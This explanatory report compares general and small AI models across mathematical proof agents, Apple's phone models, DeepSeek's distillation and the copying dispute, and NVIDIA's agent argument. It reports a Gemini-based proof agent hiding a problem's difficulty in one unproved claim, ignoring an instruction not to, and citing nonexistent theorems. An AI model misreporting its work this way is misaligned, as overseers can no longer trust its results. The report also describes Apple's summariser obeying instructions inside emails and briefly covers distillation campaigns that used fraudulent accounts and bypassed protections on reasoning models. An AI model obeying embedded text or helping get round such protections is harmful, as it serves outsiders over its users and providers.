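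DeepMind's December result also came from a team of agents. Ordinary whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this rule fails in some larger number systems. Mathematicians measure the failure with an object called a class group, and in the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of these groups. DeepMind's paper proves one of their predictions, that a part of the class group called the 5-torsion has an average size of exactly 2 across a family of number systems called imaginary quadratic fields. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding result for 3 in 1971, and 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news report, says they had not got beyond that case since.

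Cogentic, a system that coordinates agents to discover and write proofs, produced the result with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. He also used a second system, Aletheia 2, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). Both systems ran on an internal version of Gemini 4, 新智元 reports. In the earlier Aletheia, one agent proposed steps, another looked for flaws and a third fixed them, all using Gemini 3 Deep Think (InfoQ, 2026). The software was therefore specialised for mathematics, but the model it ran on came from a general family. DeepMind may have given the internal version extra mathematical training, so the result is weaker evidence for general training than OpenAI's.

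### What narrow tools and specialist companies add

Lean only checks and runs formal code, yet the most capable general models rely on it. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) shows why. When the paper's Gemini-based agent failed, it often hid the whole difficulty of a problem inside one unproved claim, and an explicit instruction not to do this had no effect. It also cited supposedly established theorems that don't exist. Lean rejects a proof with such gaps, however convincing the surrounding text.

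Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given, which may not be the one a mathematician had in mind. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that disproved a Lean translation of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous theorem, because the translation had left out a condition.

Specialist models can also work as tools for general ones. In the full version of AlphaProof Nexus, which Tsoukalas and colleagues built at DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro plans a proof and passes the unproved steps to AlphaProof. In one example, from Erdős problem 125, Gemini passed on four claims, and AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes. Gemini broke the fourth into simpler steps, and AlphaProof then finished proving it in under three minutes.

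The full version solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars each. A basic version, which used only Gemini and Lean, then solved the same nine, but cost more on the harder ones. The team tested the basic version only on problems the full version had already solved, so the test could not show whether it would solve any that the full version had missed. The saving on hard problems may not be due to AlphaProof alone, since the full version also ranked partial proofs and built on the best of them.

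Moalla and colleagues, working at Meta, tested more widely whether such additions are necessary. Their program, h1, is a simple harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working. The model edits a proof, receives Lean's error messages and tries again. If a finished proof fails the final check, a second call to a language model summarises the progress, and the work continues until the proof passes or the money runs out. The program doesn't set a plan or divide the work into roles. The table compares it with more elaborate systems running on the same main model.

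| Problems and model | Elaborate system | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| 672 undergraduate competition problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Goedel-Architect: 597 solved, $1.47 per problem | 598 solved, $1.08 per problem |
| 23 theorems at the level of PhD exams, Claude Opus 4.7 | MerLean: 10 solved, $118.35 per success | 9 solved, $43.92 per success |
| Five open Erdős problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full AlphaProof Nexus: 76% success rate, $317 per success | 82.5% success rate, $121 per success |

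The Erdős row leaves out problem 125, the case in which AlphaProof's help is easiest to see. The full AlphaProof Nexus succeeded on it, while all sixteen attempts by h1, the simple approach, failed.

These comparisons are mainly between ways of organising a general model, but Moalla and colleagues compared different models on 100 research problems with known solutions. AlphaProof, which had come close to an olympiad gold medal two years earlier, had solved 50 of them. It was at a disadvantage because it ran without the extra training on each problem that it had used at the olympiad. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive general model whose parameters anyone can download, also solved 50 in h1 with a spending limit of about 30 cents per problem, and solved 64 with a limit of $4.89.

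Harness design still made a large difference. With the same Gemini model and the same $20 limit, h1 solved 69 of 100 competition problems and another simple program solved 18, partly because the other program rewrote the whole proof after each error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives a similar example from algebra. GPT-5.5 Pro produced a wrong proof when working alone, while GPT-5.5 produced a correct one in 44 minutes inside Rethlas, a program that alternates between writing and checking. Human expertise in mathematics software therefore remains valuable, even when nobody trains a specialist model.

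Some companies build systems for mathematics alone. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Axiom Math's AxiomProver solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates and has proved open research conjectures. AxiomProver also solved all six problems at the 2026 olympiad. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, did the same in h1 for about $8 per problem, so the olympiad no longer distinguishes specialised systems from general ones. However, GPT-5.6 Sol worked from Axiom's translations of the problems into Lean.

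Another company, Harmonic, sells access to Aristotle, which combines a fine-tuned model with a search over proof steps. Aristotle reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad. It did less well on longer work, and after tens of hours had failed to turn two research papers into Lean proofs. *LeanMarathon* (2026) presents a system that completed both.

### Hard problems and routine work

On the hardest problems, general models have caught up with specialist ones or passed them. That doesn't settle which model a business should use for routine work, because a business with millions of similar tasks pays for every task and wants a model that is good enough. A laboratory attacking an open problem wants the most capable model it has, since a single success can justify the whole cost.

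Even within mathematics, the most capable model can be poor value. GPT-5.5 in h1 solved all 672 competition problems, after extra attempts at the last two, at an average cost of $17.86 per problem. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheaper general model, solved 89% of them at $1.08 per problem. A buyer who could accept that lower rate would save 94% without training a specialist. A 3-billion-parameter prover like AlphaProof might be cheaper still for smaller jobs, such as filling short gaps in Lean proofs all day, but solving famous problems doesn't test that.

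Lean also makes a cheap model safer to use in mathematics than in most other work. If DeepSeek V4 Flash produces a bad proof, Lean rejects it, and the user loses only the cost of the attempt. A support department has no such program to check a reply about a refund, so it may have to pay for a better model or for people to catch the cheaper one's mistakes.

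## Apple's small model on the phone

A business can pay for a larger model if its cheap one makes too many mistakes, but a phone maker that wants to run its model on the phone has less choice, because the model has to fit in the phone's memory. A model of 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each needs more than 14 gigabytes, which is more than an app can use on most flagship phones, according to *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that by 2026 flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Apple's main phone model has had about 3 billion parameters since 2024.

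### Reasons to run a model on the phone

Apple would have reasons to run a small model on the phone even if the cloud were free. The model can work without a signal, summarise messages without sending them off the phone, and start replying quickly. On an iPhone 15 Pro, Apple (2024) measured about 0.6 milliseconds for each prompt token, then 30 output tokens a second. The reply to a 50-token prompt therefore starts after roughly 30 milliseconds, and a mobile connection can take that long just to reach a data centre and return.

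The phone loses this lead on longer replies. At 30 tokens a second, it takes ten seconds to generate a 300-token answer. The cloud services in Erdil's 2024 example ran Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens a second, so they would generate the same answer in less than a second.

Running the model in the cloud would also cost Apple money. Suppose a phone handles 100 requests a day at 1,000 tokens each, many of them automatic, such as notification summaries. At 20 cents per million tokens, Erdil's market price for Llama 3 8B, that comes to $7.30 a year, or $730 million for 100 million phones. Apple would pay this every year, although it sells each phone only once. When the model runs on the phone, the owner has already bought the chip and pays for the electricity.

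App developers benefit too, because Apple (2025) lets them use the phone model at no charge. They still face physical limits, which the consultancy Thoughtworks' *The local inference boundary* lists as memory, battery life and a session length often capped at 4,096 tokens. A long email thread can easily exceed that cap.

### Fitting three billion parameters into a phone

Because a phone serves one user and can't batch requests, compression makes the model faster as well as smaller. The 2024 model had 2.73 billion parameters, which would take 5.5 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Apple compressed them to an average of 3.7 bits, or about 1.3 gigabytes. If the speed of reading from memory is the limit, as Erdil's formula implies for a single user, the uncompressed model would have produced about 7 tokens a second instead of 30.

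Apple's 2024 technical report describes the method, called palettisation. For each group of rows or columns, software finds the 16 values that best represent the numbers in it and puts them in a lookup table. Each parameter is then stored as a 4-bit code that points to one of those values. Some layers use 2-bit codes, which lowers the average number of bits per parameter.

In 2025 Apple cut most of the model's parameters to 2 bits each, which allows only four possible values. It simulated the rounding during training so the model could adapt to it. Even so, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.8 to 64.4, and the score on a test of following instructions fell from 85.1 to 82.3. Apple also redesigned the model so that the last 37.5% of its layers reuse stored results from earlier layers, which cut the wait for the first token by about the same percentage.

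The table shows Apple's 2025 results against other small models.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths in several languages (MGSM) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's phone model at 16 bits | 67.8 | 74.9 |
| Apple's phone model at 2 bits | 64.4 | not given |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 66.4 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 | 74.7 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 57.8 | 77.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.1 | 83.0 |

Phones run the 2-bit version of Apple's model. It scores slightly below Qwen 2.5 3B on general knowledge, but at 16 bits the Qwen model needs about eight times as much memory.

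In 2024, Apple also asked people to compare answers to 1,393 prompts, and its uncompressed model did well for its size. People preferred its answers to those of Microsoft's slightly larger Phi-3-mini by 47.7% to 28.1%, and rated the rest as ties. But they preferred the answers of Llama 3 8B, which is nearly three times as large as Apple's model, by 38.3% to 29.7%.

### How low-rank adapters work

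Apple wanted one small model to rewrite text, summarise notifications and do dozens of other jobs. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every parameter, so each job would have needed its own copy of the model. Apple instead used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues developed at Microsoft and described in *LoRA* (2021).

Most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A layer takes in a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a matrix W. LoRA keeps W fixed and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A. The layer's output h becomes:

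h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The number r, called the rank, is much smaller than d or k. Multiplying by A reduces x to r numbers, and multiplying by B expands those into d numbers, which the layer adds to its usual output. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the correction is zero and the model behaves as before. Training then adjusts only A and B.

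Apple's 2024 phone model works with lists of 3,072 numbers, so a square matrix W in the model has 3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 parameters. At rank 16, A and B each have 16 × 3,072 = 49,152 parameters. Together they have 98,304, about 1% as many as W.

This saving restricts what training can change. The product BA has as many entries as W, but at rank 16 it can respond to only 16 independent patterns in the input. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model to a new task needs few such patterns, and their tests supported this. With RoBERTa large, a language model of 355 million parameters, they trained 0.8 million adapter parameters and averaged 89.0 on eight language tests, compared with 88.9 when they trained the whole model. Most of these tests were classification tasks, and a job that requires a lot of new knowledge may need a higher rank.

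Adapters save a lot of storage when the model is large. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would take 35 terabytes, while one copy with 100 adapters would take 354 gigabytes. On Apple's phone model, a rank-16 adapter takes tens of megabytes. At 40 megabytes each, thirty adapters would take 1.2 gigabytes, compared with about 38 gigabytes for thirty separate copies of the compressed model. The phone loads the adapter it needs into memory and swaps it for another when the task changes.

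A company can also add BA to W permanently, which removes the extra arithmetic. On a server this makes it harder to batch requests for different tasks, because each task then has a different W. Phones don't have this problem, since they serve one person. But adding BA to W would undo Apple's compression, because the sums would no longer match the values in the lookup tables. Apple keeps its adapters separate from the compressed model, at 16 bits per parameter.

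The phone also has to select the right adapter for each task. *Understanding Apple's On-Device and Server Foundation Models release* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that this is easy for Apple because it controls the operating system. When someone taps a button to summarise an email, the tap identifies the task, so the software doesn't have to infer it from the text.

Summaries show why Apple needed adapters. The base model summarised well in general, but Apple found it hard to make it strictly follow its designers' specifications for summaries of emails, messages and notifications. The model also tended to follow instructions inside an email instead of summarising them. Apple's larger server model didn't do this, so Apple used it to write example summaries, filtered out most of them, and trained the adapter on the rest. In Apple's tests, the model with its adapter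 generally wrote better summaries than a comparable model. Apple didn't report how the same model did without the adapter, so we can't tell from this test how much the adapter contributed.

Outside developers can train adapters too, but each adapter works with only one version of Apple's model, so they must train a new one whenever Apple updates it. This retraining is the recurring building cost in the break-even formula. Apple advises developers to try the base model thoroughly before training an adapter.

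### The agreement with Google

Apple wrote in its 2025 report that the phone model "is not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge". From 2024 Apple also ran a larger model on its own servers, in a system called Private Cloud Compute, designed so that even Apple could not see users' data. It relied on OpenAI's ChatGPT for complex questions, according to the news site LatestLY.

Apple's server model was further behind its rivals than the phone model was. In Apple's 2025 tests, it scored 80.2 on MMLU, compared with 85.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already a year old. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple had judged Google's technology to be "the most capable foundation" for its models, according to the companies' joint statement (Google, 2026).

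Apple and Google did not disclose the terms of their deal. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cites an earlier report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. Google's economies of scope may have made the deal cheaper for Apple than catching up alone.

Apple used Gemini models in training the models behind the new version of Siri, its voice assistant, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). This sounds like distillation, though Apple didn't explain in its announcement what Gemini contributed.

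### What runs where in late 2026

In June 2026 Apple announced five models that it had built in collaboration with Google.

| Model | Parameters | Where it runs | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | On the device | Text and image understanding |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active | On Apple's most capable devices | Also expressive voices and dictation |
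| AFM 3 Cloud | undisclosed | Apple's chips in Private Cloud Compute | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud | undisclosed | Apple's chips in Private Cloud Compute | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | undisclosed | Nvidia chips in Google Cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks that use software tools |

AFM 3 Core Advanced is a mixture of experts, and even at 2 bits each, its 20 billion parameters would fill 5 gigabytes of working memory. Apple stores the whole model in flash, the slower memory that holds photos and apps, and copies only some of the experts into working memory. Reading new experts from flash for every token would be too slow, so the model selects a set for the whole prompt and changes it only occasionally while writing the answer. A large group of shared experts stays in working memory, which reduces the copying. Even so, the model requires a device with 12 gigabytes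 of memory, according to Thoughtworks.

Apple's model has broad abilities, and it did better than the company's narrower systems at both dictation and reading text aloud. Apple sets the number of active parameters to suit the task. With 1 billion active, the model produced dictation that people preferred to the previous system's by 44.7% to 17.6%. For reading text aloud, it scored 4.15 out of 5, against 3.87 for Apple's existing speech software.

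Apple's smaller phone model, AFM 3 Core, improved without getting larger. People preferred it to its 2025 predecessor on 45.6% of text prompts and preferred the older model on 23.3%. The server model improved more, with people preferring it to its predecessor by 64.7% to 8.7%. The gap between the phone and server models may therefore have widened, although Apple didn't publish a direct comparison.

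Apple released its phone software, iOS 27, on 14 September. It included the rebuilt Siri as a beta, with no date for a final version, according to BGR's *iOS 27 Release Date*. Apple added more languages on 26 October. In June, Apple had announced that it would delay the new Siri on phones and tablets in the European Union because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law.

A program that Thoughtworks calls the system orchestrator routes each request based on the length of the text, the difficulty of the reasoning, and the phone's temperature and battery. Developers can also send requests to Claude or Gemini through the same software they use for Apple's models.

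### Small models with general uses

The phone's limited memory gives Apple a strong reason to keep the model small, but not to specialise it. Dozens of features share the same 3 billion parameters, and only the adapters are specialised. Training a separate small model for each feature would take more storage and give Apple more models to update.

Privacy is a weaker reason to keep the model small if Private Cloud Compute protects data as Apple promises, because people can then use a large model without letting Apple read their messages. They still need a connection, though, and have to trust Apple's design.

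Cost matters more, although Apple covers some of it for developers. Thoughtworks reports that developers with fewer than two million downloads can use Apple's server models for free as well, so the phone model no longer saves them money. Apple still pays for the servers, and it limits how many images people can generate each day, with higher limits for those who pay for extra iCloud storage and services.

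Apple relied on larger models to build its small one, so its example doesn't show that a company can do without them. Apple made its 2024 phone model by cutting down one with 6.4 billion parameters, trained it partly on a larger model's predictions, and used its server model to write examples for the summary adapter. By 2026 Apple was also drawing on Gemini. A company that makes only small models would have to get this help elsewhere.

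Apple is also using extra memory to run larger models. The model on its most capable devices grew from 3 billion parameters to 20 billion in two years, though Apple limits how much of the model is active at once.

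## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models: small models taught by a large one

Apple trained its phone model on a larger model's predictions, a technique called distillation. The larger model is the teacher, and the model that learns from its outputs is the student. In a well-known example from January 2025, DeepSeek released six student models alongside R1, a large model that reasons at length before it answers. The students had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and some could run on a laptop.

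### Three ways to learn from a teacher

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and software then chooses one. Suppose a support message begins "I would like a", and the teacher gives "refund" a probability of 70%, "replacement" 25% and "discount" 5%. In ordinary training, the student would see a message in which the customer happened to write "refund", and training would count every other word as wrong. In distillation, the student is trained to match all three probabilities, so it also learns that "replacement" was a reasonable guess.

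Training works by lowering a number called the loss, which measures how far the student is from its target. The standard loss for distillation is:

L = −τ² Σ p_i log q_i

Here p_i is the probability that the teacher gives to token i, q_i is the student's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With τ set to 1 for now, the loss is 0.87 if the student gives the three words 50%, 30% and 20%. The lowest possible loss is 0.75, which the student would reach by matching the teacher exactly. This minimum is above zero because the teacher gives probability to more than one word.

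The symbol τ stands for temperature. A model first gives each token a raw score z_i, then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

A higher temperature evens the probabilities out. At τ = 2 the teacher's 70%, 25% and 5% become 54%, 32% and 14%, so the unlikely words have more influence on the student's training. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), thought that much of a teacher's knowledge lay in these small probabilities. A higher temperature also weakens the training signal, and the factor τ² makes up for that. Hinton and colleagues got better results by mixing this loss with the ordinary one, since a small student can't match its teacher exactly and it helps if its errors lean towards the right answer. The thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) points out that the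 method resembles an earlier one by Bucilă and colleagues.

To match the teacher's probabilities, a developer needs to see them, which usually means owning the teacher or downloading an open-weight one. Training on text that the teacher wrote requires much less access. The developer sends the teacher questions, saves the answers and fine-tunes the student on them. The student doesn't learn the probabilities the teacher gave to other words, but the developer can remove wrong answers before training. Anyone who can buy answers from a model can do this, so companies find it hard to prevent.

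Both methods usually have the student learn from text that it did not write. In use, the student has to continue from its own words, and an early mistake can take it somewhere its lessons never covered. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the attempts and the teacher grade them, token by token. For an attempt with tokens x_1, x_2 and so on, a common loss is:

L = Σ_t [ log q(x_t) − log p(x_t) ]

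Training lowers this loss, averaged over many attempts. If the student wrote a token it gave a 20% chance and the teacher gave only 0.1%, that token adds 5.3 to the loss, which shows where the attempt went wrong. In reinforcement learning, the student may instead get a single mark for the whole answer. Having the teacher grade an answer also costs less than having it write one, just as input tokens cost less than output tokens.

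### DeepSeek's experiment

DeepSeek chose the second method, training on the teacher's text. Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training set of 804,745 samples. About 600,000 of them came from an intermediate version of R1, which answered each question several times. The team kept only correct answers and removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. The remaining 200,000 or so covered writing, translation, factual questions and other general work, and came largely from the training data for DeepSeek-V3, the general model that shares R1's base. Mathematics and code made up 75% of the set.

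The team then fine-tuned six existing models on these samples, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. To test whether the teacher was necessary, it also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without one, using reinforcement learning. That model attempted problems in mathematics, coding and science, and learned from whether its answers were right.

The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt, averaged over several attempts. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming-contest problems.

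| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
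| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The distilled 32B model beat the one trained by reinforcement learning on every test, by nearly 26 points on AIME. The distilled 7B model also beat the reinforcement-learning model on AIME, despite being less than a quarter of its size. But the 7B model had started from a version of Qwen made for mathematics, and it scored lower on the other two tests.

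Distillation also took much less computation. The reinforcement learning ran for more than 10,000 steps of 512 answers each, so the model generated over five million answers. The distilled model was trained on about 800,000 existing answers, two or three times over. That training would cost roughly $2,000 to $3,500, assuming six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, chips running at 40% of their peak speed, and a price of $2 per chip-hour.

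The comparison favours distillation by leaving out the cost of the teacher. Guo and colleagues put the cost of R1 and its samples at $294,000, including only $10,000 for the samples. That total excludes R1's base model, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 3,400 times as many as the sample set contains. But the comparison also understates how good the students could be, because DeepSeek gave them no reinforcement learning after distillation and expected that adding some would improve them substantially.

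Small models may also need a teacher more than large ones do. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither made meaningful progress on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A different 7B model, already trained on mathematics, improved, but only to 22.3% on AIME.

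The smallest distilled model scored 20 points higher than GPT-4o on AIME but 16 points lower on each of the other two tests. It had learned to work through competition problems without becoming a better model overall. GPT-4o was also a weak baseline in mathematics because it answered without long reasoning. OpenAI's o1, which reasoned at length, scored 79.2% on AIME.

These scores are out of date. MedGemma 27B's medical results and the gains in Apple's phone model suggest that small models could do more by 2026, but those results came from different tests and can't be compared with the scores in the table.

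### What a distilled model saves

The student with 32 billion parameters needs about as much arithmetic per token as R1, because R1 is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The student does save memory. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes 64 gigabytes and fits on a single H100, while R1 needs more than a full server of eight. That matters a great deal to a hospital or factory running its own machine for a few dozen people. A large provider with thousands of users at once would gain much less, because it can already spread the cost of R1's memory among them. The 7B and 14B students also need less arithmetic, but they are less accurate.

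Reasoning models also write a lot before they answer. On 366 competition problems, R1 produced an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's whole answers averaged 711 tokens. DeepSeek's distilled models learned from samples in the same long style. In the earlier example, a specialist cost $0.50 per million tokens and the general model $5. If the specialist wrote 12 times as many tokens, it would cost more per message than the general model. The extra reasoning may be worth paying for on a hard problem, but a question about a refund rarely needs it.

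### When distillation beats ordinary training

DeepSeek already had its teacher. A company without one must decide whether to train one or spend the same computing power on the small model directly. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple studied this choice in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, using the probability-matching method, and measured how well each student predicted ordinary English text.

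The computation needed to produce a student has up to three parts. Training the student takes about six operations per parameter per token. Running the teacher to produce probabilities takes about two operations per teacher parameter for each token the student is trained on. Training the teacher, if it is not already trained, takes six per teacher parameter for each token the teacher is trained on.

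For example, if a 3-billion-parameter student trains on a trillion tokens and its 30-billion-parameter teacher trained on 600 billion, running the teacher takes 3.3 times as much compute as training the student. Training the teacher takes 6 times as much.

| Situation | Cost per student |
|---|---|
| One student, and the teacher must be trained first | 10.3 |
| One student, and the teacher already exists | 4.3 |
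| Ten students share a new teacher and its stored outputs | 1.9 |

The company could instead spend the same budget on ordinary training. In the first row, that would let the student train on about ten times as much text, if the company could find it. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always does better when a company wants a single small model and has no teacher, so such a company should not build a teacher just for this purpose. Distillation can do better when the teacher already exists, or when it will also serve customers or teach other students.

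Even then, ordinary training always matches distillation given enough text and computing power, because the student model's size eventually limits it more than the quality of its training does. Smaller students reach this point sooner. Distillation is therefore most useful to a developer whose budget is modest for the size of model it wants.

Busbridge and colleagues found that, past a certain point, a better teacher produced a worse student, apparently because the student could no longer imitate it. When they counted all the compute used for the teacher, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student. For a very small model, then, a mid-sized open-weight teacher might do as well as an expensive frontier model.

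These results concern models trained from scratch to predict text. DeepSeek's students were already trained and needed to learn a style of reasoning from a fairly small set of examples, so the thresholds in *Distillation Scaling Laws* may not apply to them. In both cases, though, somebody has to pay for the teacher, and the cost per student falls as more students are trained from it.

### Small generalists and small specialists

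A frontier laboratory is best placed to use distillation, because it already has a large model and millions of paying customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that these laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. They sell these versions mostly for general use, which lowers the price a specialised model has to beat.

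Whether a student model becomes a generalist or a specialist depends on what its developer asks the teacher. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes both. In 2025 Alibaba researchers broadened their smaller Qwen models by using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating AI agents on programming problems, then trained a smaller model only to write such plans. The Chinese government encourages distillation to bring cheap AI into factories, where narrow models may be enough.

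Distillation therefore favours smaller models much more clearly than narrower ones. It can also lower the cost of building a specialist, and so the number of tokens the model must process to break even. If the training in DeepSeek's experiment cost $3,000, a company saving $4.50 per million tokens would recover that after about 670 million tokens. Staff, testing and the teacher's answers would add to the bill, but a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to pay for an expensive answer once and train on it repeatedly.

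Distillation still requires a large general model. DeepSeek's distilled models learned their reasoning from R1 and started from models built by Alibaba or Meta. If every developer waited for someone else to build the next large model, small models would soon stop improving through distillation. Guo and colleagues similarly concluded that further progress would probably require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

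### The dispute over copying

The developer of a frontier model pays for the teacher, but a rival can train on the teacher's answers for the price of the tokens. At an assumed $50 per million, the 4.3 billion tokens in DeepSeek's sample set would cost about $215,000. Distillation itself is not illegal, but OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms prohibit it without permission.

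In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is about twenty times the number of samples DeepSeek used to train its distilled models. Anthropic argued that rivals could acquire capabilities this way with a fraction of the time and money needed to develop them. It also warned that the resulting models were unlikely to keep safeguards such as those that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons.

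US officials raised the complaint with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory about the copying of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. According to the agencies, the companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, partly through resellers that hid who was sending the requests, and DeepSeek used such campaigns to train both V3 and R1.

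DeepSeek's account is different. Guo and colleagues wrote that V3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. But they said the team had not deliberately included OpenAI's output in the final phase of the base model's training. This statement does not cover later training.

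China's commerce ministry replied the day after the advisory. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a common practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry accused the United States of double standards and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. A US official quoted by Reuters said Chinese officials at the Chengdu meeting had been willing to consider acting against intellectual-property theft but had made no specific commitment.

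Outsiders have had little evidence for judging accusations of distillation. In July, researchers objected that US claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 lacked proof, and some credited the model's own technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). It reported that attackers had used a new method to bypass the encryption on its reasoning models, but offered no hard evidence that they were linked to Moonshot (Johnson, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, 2026). Companies have reasons to withhold such evidence, since it could teach others how to avoid detection, but they also have a commercial interest in restricting cheaper competitors.

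Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. A US official told Reuters that the government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic has since attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic's figures nor the government's measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

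The laboratories have made copying harder. In October, Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation in ways that could draw out Claude's reasoning, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. By mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation.

The most recent reports suggest that the safeguards are having an effect. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but missed that date partly because distilling American models had become harder, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters report, published in The Business Times. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips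 in overseas data centres and could push the release into 2027. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the safeguards or the chip rule is slowing Chinese developers more.

Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design makes it as capable as models three or four times its size. Businesses outside China have a stake in whether such designs can replace distillation from foreign models. Airbnb, for example, relies heavily on Qwen, which the US agencies say Alibaba improved through distillation. Models like Qwen may improve more slowly if their developers can no longer distil frontier models.

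## NVIDIA's case for small models in AI agents

Distillation lowers the cost of building a small model, but a company still needs enough suitable work to keep it in use. AI agents may provide that work. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, with tools such as a search engine, a database or an email account. Many of the steps are simple and recur constantly. Belcak and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA argued in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that small models should handle most steps and large models the rest.

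### Narrow, repeated calls

When a customer asks an agent for a refund, the model reads the message and chooses a tool that looks up the order. Software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model then has to read everything again to choose the next step, because it keeps no memory between calls. If the instructions and tool descriptions come to 3,000 tokens and each step adds 500, the model reads 155,000 tokens over 20 steps and might write only 2,000.

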